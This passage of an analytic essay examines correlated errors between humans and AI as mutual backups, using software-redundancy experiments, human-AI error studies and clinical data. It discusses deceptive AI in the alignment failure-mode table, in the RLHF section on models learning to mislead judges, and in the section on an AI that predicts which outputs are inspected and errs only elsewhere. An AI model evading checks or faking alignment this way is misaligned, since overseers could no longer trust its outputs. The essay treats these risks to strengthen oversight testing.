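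The covariance is zero whenever one part has the same miss rate on every case, however much the other's varies. This supports part of Radpour's argument, because an AI that never tires prevents fatigue from creating a correlation. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards by day and 50% at night, when a third of the hazards occur, and the AI misses 30% at any hour, each misses 30% overall. Both miss the same hazard 6% of the time by day and 15% at night, which averages 9%, the product of 30% and 30%. If the AI also did worse at night, for example because its cameras needed daylight, and missed 20% by day and 50% at night, they would both miss 11% of hazards. But performing the same at all hours does not make the AI equally good at all hazards. For both the researcher and the AI, a frayed cable may be harder or easier to spot than a static charge at any time of day.

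### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because using the same tests for every program could have filtered out shared mistakes.

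The experimenters ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared every result with that of an earlier, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 cases of joint failure, a tenth as many.

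Some pairs of programs were much further from independence. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so independence would predict less than one shared failure. The least reliable of the 27 programs failed 9,656 times, but on only 36 of those 323 cases, so it would have been a much better backup despite failing ten times as often as the Irvine program. The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller describe averages over many possible programs, and a particular pair can be far from the average.

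Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. But programs with similar faults didn't always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. That mistake made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code. This is a problem for Radpour's argument, because a person and an AI could go wrong for different reasons and still fail on the same cases.

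The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the development process was casual, the problem small and the 200 acceptance tests too few. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates, and that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method closely related to the critics' own, whose results were also inconsistent with the programs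 failing independently.

The reply is one side's account, but the critics' evidence, as described there, doesn't answer the statistical point. Better development might reduce the correlation, but only data on joint failures could show that it had. Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for this one problem and said the result might not extend to others.

They found that redundancy still helped. A single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. Based on the programs' separate failure rates, the vote would have failed on only about 1 case per million if failures had been independent. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

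AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help, show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in programs by different agents and in different programming languages.

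Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but voting removed failures unique to one program and left a block of shared failures almost intact. One program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. The groups that failed at all still averaged about 416 failures.

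*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44%, respectively, of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all of them. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions. The baseline assumes every test is equally hard, so these percentages don't separate varying difficulty from other causes of shared failures, though either leaves a user without a working backup.

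### From programs to people

These experiments show that working separately does not make failures independent, but the size of their correlation can't be used to estimate the correlation between a person and an AI. The 27 students all worked on one problem in one programming language, and the coding agents were all AI models. A researcher and an AI may differ more than two students do, which would reduce the covariance, or they may have difficulty with the same hazards.

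People also make more random errors than programs do. A program that fails on a given input usually fails on it every time, which is how the Irvine program could fail on all 323 of the Virginia program's cases. A researcher may overlook a frayed cable today and notice it tomorrow. Strigini and colleagues distinguish two ways a second detector can help. It repeats a task prone to random error, and it may be good at cases that are hard for the first. The first benefit remains even if the same cases are hard for both. In the example of the 100 hazards, the researcher's and the first AI's miss rates rise and fall together perfectly, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.22 because much of what each misses is still due to chance.

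Radpour's multiplication is therefore most accurate for lapses that could happen with any hazard. If the researcher had a 20% chance of missing every hazard, the joint failure rate would be 6% whichever hazards the AI tended to miss, provided that the two worked separately. If the researcher instead missed the same 20 hazards every time, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how many of those 20 the AI caught. To find its own rate, a laboratory needs a record of which hazards the researcher and the AI each miss.

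## Finding and measuring errors that the person and the AI share

A laboratory that tests a random sample of hazards may meet few of the ones that defeat both the researcher and the AI. It can look for these before testing, by listing the conditions in which each is likely to fail and marking those that appear on both lists. The list might begin like this:

| Condition | Researcher likely to miss it | AI likely to miss it | Shared origin |
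|---|---|---|---|
| Frayed cable at the end of a night shift | Yes | No | None |
| Spill outside the camera's view | No | Yes | None |
| Build-up of static charge | Yes | Yes | The hazard gives few signs |
| Hazard missing from the safety manual | Yes | Yes | The researcher trained with the manual, and the AI's instructions quote it |
| Chemical in a mislabelled bottle | Yes | Yes | Both read the same label |
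| Gas leak near a broken sensor | Yes | Yes | Both rely on the same sensor |

In the first two rows, the researcher and the AI can cover for each other. The last three rows are common-cause failures, in which one event or condition affects both and makes them fail together. Some of these are easy to prevent. For example, a second gas sensor would prevent the failure in the last row, but detecting the static charge would require a new kind of measurement.

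### Tracing what the parts have in common

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share when one writes software and the other checks it: training data, the underlying model, the training procedure and vendor, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying the second system from another company changes the vendor and perhaps the underlying model, but both systems probably learned from much of the same public text.

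A person and an AI can share several of these too. The researcher may have studied textbooks that are also in the AI's training data, and both may work from the same manual. A shared standard like the manual is especially dangerous because the researcher and the AI can both follow it perfectly and still miss a hazard it omits. Ron and colleagues traced some of their coding agents' failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Two readings were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers in borderline cases.

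The list should record causes as well as symptoms. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand, they found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Two such programs may rarely fail together in one set of tests but often in another.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies this method to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers increasingly plan to combine several alignment techniques so that some still work when others fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 10%.

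The analysis covers seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
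- Representation engineering adjusts the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

In the table below, a cross means that Dung and Mai judge the technique vulnerable to the failure mode, and a question mark means that they are unsure.

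| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | | | | ? | | × | × |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | × | × | × | × | | | ? |
| The AI learns early to pretend that it is aligned | × | × | × | | × | | |
| AIs collude | | × | × | × | | | ? |
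| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | × | × | × | × | | | |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | × | × | × | × | | | |
| The AI generalises from its training in dangerous ways | × | × | × | × | × | × | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit into existing training methods, but they share five failure modes, so using all three may give little more protection than using one. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI, which developers may be unwilling to pay for.

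Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the marks in their table depend heavily on judgement. In their discussion, they say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the table. They also discuss sudden jumps in capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but give it a question mark in the table. If the table followed the discussion, iterated amplification would have four crosses instead of two, and Scientist AI would have two instead of one.

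A cross also marks any non-negligible chance of failure, so 5% and 90% look the same. Two techniques with a cross in the same row may fail on different occasions, and two that share no cross may still fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did because of unrelated mistakes. A table like this can help a laboratory choose which conditions to test, but it cannot be used to work out the error correlation needed to calculate the chance of joint failure.

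### Telling shared errors from coincidence

To measure shared errors, the laboratory has to give the researcher and the AI the same hazards separately and count how many both miss. Suppose that out of 100 hazards, the researcher misses 20 and the AI misses 30, including 10 that the researcher also misses. If their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 20 × 30 / 100 = 6. Ghanem divides the observed number by the expected number, which here gives about 1.7. A ratio of 1 indicates independence.

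Some overlap above 6 could be luck. Nogueira and colleagues measure this by asking how much the overlap would vary if each part's misses fell at random among the tests. For N tests, of which one part fails F and the other G, the standard deviation is

√(F × G × (N − F) × (N − G) / (N² × (N − 1))).

In the laboratory the standard deviation is about 1.8, so an overlap of 10 is about 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 10 or more about 3% of the time. With 1,000 hazards and the same proportions, the overlap would be almost 7 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance would not plausibly explain it.

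Nogueira and colleagues also analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, so that a few hard cases would not dominate the result. A laboratory could likewise analyse easy and hard hazards separately to learn why the person and the AI miss the same ones. But to judge whether the AI is a useful backup, the laboratory needs to know how often both miss the same hazard across the whole set.

### How often people and AI models make the same errors

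In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether people and AI models can spot fake photographic evidence. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as those of dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators each make a fake version of every photograph. Then 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images each, while four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged all 1,400.

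The correlation between people's correctness and a model's ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 across models, while between two models it ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. People sometimes noticed that a scene made no sense, a clue the models rarely used. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models classified it as real with high confidence.

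Even a weak correlation between the errors of people and models matters when one serves as a backup for the other. Tan and colleagues describe these errors as largely uncorrelated, but the majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of images. Only the models were wrong on another 18.8%, and only the people on another 10.4%, so the models were wrong on 34.0% in total and the people on 25.6%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 8.7% of images. The actual rate was about 75% higher. Since the models never called a real photograph fake, all the shared errors were fakes that both accepted as real.

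Most of the correlation can come from some generators' fakes being harder to detect than others'. People missed 7% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 51.5% from the hardest, while the models missed 2.4% and 94.1% on average. If people's and models' misses were independent within each generator's images, these differences alone would produce a correlation of about 0.25 across all the fakes. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this effect of varying difficulty.

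*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared the everyday reasoning of people and 46 AI models and found that they were inconsistent in similar ways. Both sometimes changed their answers when a single word in a question changed. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the questions again, so inattention and guessing don't explain all their errors. A person and an AI could therefore be poor backups for each other on such questions, even if they complement each other on photographs.

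### Forecasts, and attempts to make an AI err differently

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing how accurate it is. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity with some error. If the person knew exactly how the estimates related to the truth, any new information from the AI would help. Without that knowledge, the person can't rule out that the AI's estimates mostly repeat their mistakes.

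Byun and Wilder prove that the person can always gain if the AI's estimates have at least some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If δ is 0.5 and v is 20%, γ must be below 0.1. If v is 60%, the limit rises to 0.3. So when errors are positively correlated, the guarantee is easiest to obtain for people whose own estimates are poor. Byun and Wilder regard this as a move towards replacing people instead of complementing them.

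They then measured the correlation on two sets of forecasts. They compared expert forecasters with GPT-5 on 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. They also compared people's predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini. Finally, they tried to make the models' errors differ from people's by changing the instructions.

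| Instruction to the model | Error correlation, future events | Error correlation, survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the human error and overcorrect for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Reason differently from its own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human forecaster | 0.985 | Not tested |
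| Ignore background information | 0.967 | Not tested |

Byun and Wilder tried 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, and only one made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and AI predictions reduced the mean squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone, although the AI's own predictions became less accurate. Telling the model to correct for human error raised the correlation on future events. Byun and Wilder conclude that instructions are an unreliable way to produce different errors, and that developers may need to train models for this purpose.

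The figure of 0.963 calls for caution because Byun and Wilder calculate an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and both forecasters face the same outcome. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions turn out "yes", scored as 1, and the rest "no", scored as 0. If two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86, because both are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no.

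The forecasts were also strangely inaccurate. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, although always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 or better. Telling GPT-5 to go against typical forecasters more than halved its error, which suggests that many of the original forecasts were in the wrong direction. These results are therefore weak evidence about how often competent forecasters and AI models fail together. The survey experiments, where people predicted the size of an effect, are a better guide, and their correlation of 0.216 is closer to what Tan and colleagues found.

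### A second AI is usually a poor substitute for a person

If an organisation replaces the person with another AI, the errors tend to overlap more. In the study of fake photographs, all four models missed the same 38.8% of fakes. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 9.9%, based on their average miss rate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. It matters for oversight because identical wrong answers look like confirmation and hide the disagreement that would reveal a need for checking.

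*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, including across vendors, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

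In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 yes-or-no forecasts, though the shared outcomes inflate this figure too. Spiro also suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Before ChatGPT's release, people's average forecasting errors across five topics followed a pattern similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few to establish this, and the similarity disappeared in questions settled after the release.

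### Training on human approval can leave the errors people miss

Training can also create shared errors. Suppose an AI errs on 10% of cases and a person checking its work catches 80% of those errors, so errors get through in 2% of cases. Its developers then train the AI on the person's verdicts, and the training removes every error the person would have caught but none of the others.

| | Before training | After training |
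|---|---|---|
| AI errs | 10% of cases | 2% of cases |
| Person catches | 80% of the errors | None of the errors |
| Joint failure | 2% of cases | 2% of cases |
| Joint failure predicted from the person's original 20% miss rate | 2% of cases | 0.4% of cases |

The AI has improved, and the person has fewer errors to correct. But joint failure is five times as common as the calculation predicts, and the person no longer adds any protection because the hybrid now fails exactly as often as the AI alone.

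Training could also make joint failure more common. If it fixes half of the errors that the person used to catch and makes the other half convincing enough to pass, the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 6%. But the person now misses all of the remaining errors, so joint failure triples from 2% to 6%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how training a model on human approval affects people's ability to judge its work. People approved more answers after the model was trained, but the answers were not necessarily correct more often. On question answering, the share of answers that people misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one version of the training and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On programming tasks, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

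These percentages count both correct answers that people rejected and wrong answers that they accepted, so they are not joint failure rates. But people also accepted wrong answers substantially more often after the training. If training had only removed the errors that people catch, the answers should have become more accurate. The results suggest that the models also learned to make wrong answers more convincing. Models trained with a better reward misled people far less often.

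Ghanem's ratio can detect this problem if someone else plants errors for comparison. In the example above, the person still misses 20% of planted errors of the original kind but misses all of the AI's own errors. The ratio is 100% / 20% = 5, which is also the factor by which the independence calculation underestimates joint failure. Testing the person only on planted errors would show that their skill is unchanged, but not that it no longer helps them catch the AI's errors.

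### An AI that aims to pass the check

Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for accidents, because a cable doesn't fray more often where nobody is looking. It is less reasonable for an AI that aims to pass a check, whether because training rewarded passing or because the AI pursues a goal its developers would reject. Suppose a person inspects one in five of the AI's reports. If errors fall at random, the inspections cover 20% of them on average. But an AI that can predict which reports the person will inspect can keep those correct and make errors only in the others.

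A low joint failure rate in past tests is weak evidence about the future if the AI may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Dung and Mai include among their failure modes an AI that pretends to be aligned until people deploy it or can no longer stop it. Such an AI could pass every test it recognised. Adding more checks would help little if they all had the same weakness. A laboratory can make its inspections less predictable and ask people to try to get errors past the inspectors, but it can't treat the AI's ordinary test results as a random sample of what it might do.

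### How many cases a test needs

Even when errors are accidental, showing that joint failure is rare takes many cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials with no joint failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

| Upper bound on joint failure | Trials needed with no joint failures | Trials needed if one occurs |
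|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Passing a short test is weak evidence that a program is reliable. Ron and colleagues tested 48 programs that had each passed 200 random tests, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on each program's failure rate. When the researchers ran a million cases, 21 programs failed at least once, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests.

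If the claim is about the share of hazards that get through, each trial must be a hazard. If 1% of a laboratory's cases are hazardous, finding 30,000 hazards would take about 3 million cases. The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand photographs of the same 300 workbenches may provide little more evidence than 300 photographs, which would support an upper bound of only 1 in 100.

If errors in Radpour's laboratory were independent, the person and the AI would both fail on 6% of hazards. The laboratory therefore can't realistically aim for a run with no joint failures and needs to estimate their rate instead. If the true rate is 6%, testing 100 hazards gives a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show that the hybrid catches at least 90% of hazards. Testing about 540 would reduce the margin to 2 points.

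A laboratory can save some of the researcher's time by measuring the conditional miss rate, the share of the AI's misses that the researcher also misses. If the AI is known to miss 1 hazard in 100, keeping joint failure below 1 in 10,000 requires a conditional miss rate below 1%. To demonstrate that rate, the researcher must catch every one of about 300 AI misses. The laboratory must still run the AI on about 30,000 hazards to find those misses, but the researcher examines only the misses, mixed with enough other cases to disguise them. Planting errors would be quicker, but people may catch planted errors more easily than the AI's own.

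### When an estimate stops being valid

An estimate of joint failure applies to a particular person, AI and mix of cases. Among the fake photographs, if misses were independent within each generator's images, about 48% of the fakes from the hardest generator would get past both the average person and the average model, compared with only about 0.2% of those from the easiest. A court that measured joint failure on last year's fakes could therefore badly misjudge the rate for this year's, even if its staff and AI had not changed.

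Byun and Wilder tested whether a relationship between human and AI forecasts carries over to new topics. They fitted a formula for combining the forecasts using data from every topic but one, then applied it to the remaining topic. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, this formula's mean squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to the topic itself. For questions about prices, the formula from other topics did better, possibly because it was fitted to more data. The change in error was hard to predict from the topic alone.

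A new version of the AI can invalidate the estimate too, even if it is more accurate. Suppose an update reduces the laboratory AI's miss rate from 30% to 20%, the same as the researcher's. If the old AI's errors were uncorrelated with the researcher's, the joint failure rate was 6%. With the new AI, it is 4% plus 16% times the error correlation, so it rises above 6% if the correlation exceeds 0.125. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate AI models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A laboratory would have to test whether their errors also become more similar to people's.

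To repeat the test with a new AI, the laboratory can keep the researcher's original judgements of the hazards and run only the new AI on the same cases, provided the researcher made those judgements without seeing the earlier AI's answers. This works as long as the researcher's skill and the mix of hazards have not changed, and the new AI was not trained on the test cases.

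## Deciding who is right when the person and the AI disagree

When a person and an AI make different errors, one is often right where the other is wrong, but the hybrid benefits only if it picks the right answer. Suppose the researcher answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, some hazardous and some safe. The AI is right in 70, and their errors are uncorrelated. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, where the researcher is right 24 times and the AI 14 times. If the hybrid keeps every answer they agree on, its accuracy depends only on how it settles those 38.

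| How the hybrid settles the 38 disagreements | Settled correctly | Accuracy over all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 14 | 70% |
| Toss a coin | 19 | 75% |
| Always follow the researcher | 24 | 80% |
| Pick the right answer every time | 38 | 94% |

Settling disagreements by coin toss gives an accuracy equal to the average of the person's and the AI's, however strongly their errors are correlated. The accuracy of each is the share of cases that both get right plus the share in which they disagree and that one is right. One of the two is right in every disagreement, so the average of their accuracies includes half of the disagreements, and the coin also gets half of them right.

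The last row gives the maximum accuracy of a hybrid that chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. Such a hybrid cannot be right when both are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 100% minus the joint failure rate. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a hybrid can sometimes give an answer that neither part proposed, for example by averaging two estimates, and this limit does not apply to it.

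To beat the researcher, the hybrid has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly, or 63%. In general, the share it needs to exceed is

1/2 + (difference between the two accuracies) / (2 × share of cases in disagreement).

Correlated errors make this harder. With an error correlation of about 0.5, the researcher and the AI would both be wrong on 15 cases and disagree on only 20, and the researcher would be right in 15 of those 20. The hybrid's highest possible accuracy falls to 85%, and it has to settle more than 75% of disagreements correctly to beat the researcher alone. If the researcher and the AI are equally accurate, settling more than half correctly is enough, though a high correlation leaves few disagreements to gain from.

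### Counting corrections and harmful interventions

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* sorts cases into eight patterns. Each pattern has three digits, which show whether the person's initial answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are right (1) or wrong (0).

| Pattern | Person | AI | Final answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | The hybrid keeps a correct shared answer |
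| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The hybrid rejects a correct shared answer |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The person's answer corrects the AI's |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI's error displaces the person's correct answer |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The AI's answer corrects the person's |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person's error displaces the AI's correct answer |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The hybrid rejects a wrong shared answer |
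| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The hybrid keeps a wrong shared answer |

Let each pattern's digits also stand for the share of cases that follow it. If the final answer always follows an agreement, patterns 110 and 001 never occur. The paper's theorem is that the hybrid then achieves complementarity exactly when

101 > 010 and 011 > 100.

When the person and the AI disagree, decisions that side with the person must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that side with the AI.

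Counting proves it. The final answer is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, while the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the hybrid's cancels the patterns they share:

hybrid's accuracy − AI's accuracy = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110).

The person is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so

hybrid's accuracy − person's accuracy = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110).

When the final answer follows every agreement, the last bracket in each line is zero, and what remains is the theorem. When it doesn't, the hybrid achieves complementarity exactly when

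101 − 010 > 110 − 001 and 011 − 100 > 110 − 001.

In this general version, a hybrid can reject some correct answers that the person and the AI share, as long as the net harm is smaller than the net benefit of each part's corrections.

If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the hybrid gives the answer they agree on whenever they agree, only the comparison of 101 with 010 matters, because a hybrid that beats the AI also beats the person. An organisation with a more accurate AI therefore needs to know whether people do more good than harm when they overrule it.

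The theorem shows that a test of a new hybrid should record the person's answer before they see the advice, the AI's answer, the final answer and the correct answer. It doesn't predict whether the hybrid will succeed, since the counts require known correct answers.

### Low correlation with a loss, high correlation with a gain

The paper applies the theorem to seven clinical studies, and two of them show how little error correlation can reveal about the result. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions in 504 video clips. The published counts are:

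| Pattern | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | 82 | 1,126 |
| Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

In the knee study, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. Both were wrong on 83 judgements, compared with about 73 if their errors had been independent, which gives an error correlation of only 0.04. If every disagreement had been settled in favour of whichever was right, accuracy would have been about 95%. The hybrid was right 77% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

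The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 507 cases. The final answer was right in 248 of them (49%), slightly less than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Always following the AI would have been right in 56%. The final answer matched the radiologist's in 440 cases, of which 202 were right (101) and 238 were wrong (010), so the condition 101 > 010 fails.

Errors overlapped far more in the colorectal study. The endoscopists and the AI were both wrong 1,371 times, about twice the 663 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.36, and settling every disagreement correctly would have given a score of only 87%. Yet the hybrid scored 80%, against 77% for the endoscopists and 73% for the AI. It settled 69% of the 2,572 disagreements correctly, compared with 58% if it had always followed the endoscopists. When it sided with the endoscopist, it was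 right 954 times and wrong 251 times. When it sided with the AI, it was right 827 times and wrong 540 times.

The table repeats these calculations for all seven studies. The last column gives the share of disagreements in which the more accurate of the two, the person or the AI, was right. A hybrid that accepts every answer they agree on has to be right in a larger share of disagreements to do better than either alone.

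| Study | Person | AI | Hybrid | Ceiling | Error correlation | Settled correctly | Share to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (simulated AI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 0.04 | 49% | 56% |
| Heart recordings (simulated AI) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 0.35 | 55% | 68% |
| Risk of intestinal bleeding (simulated AI) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 0.16 | 52% | 68% |
| Inflammatory bowel lesions (simulated AI) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 0.37 | 56% | 57% |
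| Ulcerative colitis (simulated AI) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 0.13 | 58% | 55% |
| Spinal X-rays (real AI) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 0.01 | 86% | 52% |
| Colorectal lesions (real AI) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 0.36 | 69% | 58% |

The three hybrids that outperformed both the person and the AI alone had error correlations of 0.01, 0.13 and 0.36, while the four that didn't had correlations of 0.04, 0.16, 0.35 and 0.37. A low correlation raised the best possible performance but did not ensure that people came close to it.

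These data have several weaknesses. The knee study simulated its AI, so its correlation of 0.04 can't show whether a real AI would make different errors from radiologists, though the study is still evidence of how radiologists handle disagreement. In three of the studies, the counts exceed the number of readers multiplied by the number of cases. For example, 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would produce 1,440 judgements, but the reported count is 1,548.

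The counts suggest that clinicians in the four failed studies overruled the AI too readily. The paper instead attributes the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in those studies, the final answer matched the clinician's own in 68% to 87% of disagreements. The radiologists rejected the AI's correct advice in 238 of 284 cases and adopted its wrong advice in only 21 of 223. They would have done better to overrule the AI less often, or to choose more carefully when to overrule it.

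### How the endoscopists chose, and how large their gain was

In the original report on the colorectal study, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) explain how the endoscopists did better. The researchers asked them how confident they were in each diagnosis and how confident the AI seemed. The AI's label could change or vanish from one frame of the video to the next, and the endoscopists apparently took a steady label as a sign of confidence and a flickering one as a sign of uncertainty.

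Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for both the endoscopists and the AI. Without the AI's diagnosis, the endoscopists were right 64% of the time when their confidence was very low and 85% when it was very high. The AI was right 67% of the time when its confidence seemed very low and 91% when it seemed very high. When the endoscopists disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 28% of cases if its confidence seemed very low and 89% if it seemed very high. Their own confidence had less influence. They switched in 74% of cases when it was low and 60% when it was very high.

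The size of the gain depends on how one scores the AI. The 73% figure counts an output as an error if the endoscopist found it uncertain or didn't notice it. An automatic procedure read the same outputs and still counted uncertain ones as errors. By that measure the AI scored 79.3%, which reduces the hybrid's advantage from about 7 points to about 1. Excluding the uncertain and unnoticed outputs raises the AI's accuracy to 84.9%, but the remaining cases are fewer and probably easier.

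A simple rule might have done as well as the endoscopists' judgement. The rule would use the AI's answer whenever the endoscopist saw a clear one, and the endoscopist's unaided diagnosis in the remaining 1,500 or so cases. It would have matched the actual hybrid if the unaided diagnoses in those remaining cases were right about 52% of the time, which is how often the endoscopists' unaided diagnoses were right across all the cases that count as AI errors.

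The study also separated the unaided and aided diagnoses of each video by at least two weeks, so some answers may have changed because of ordinary inconsistency rather than the AI's advice.

### Confidence alone cannot guarantee a gain

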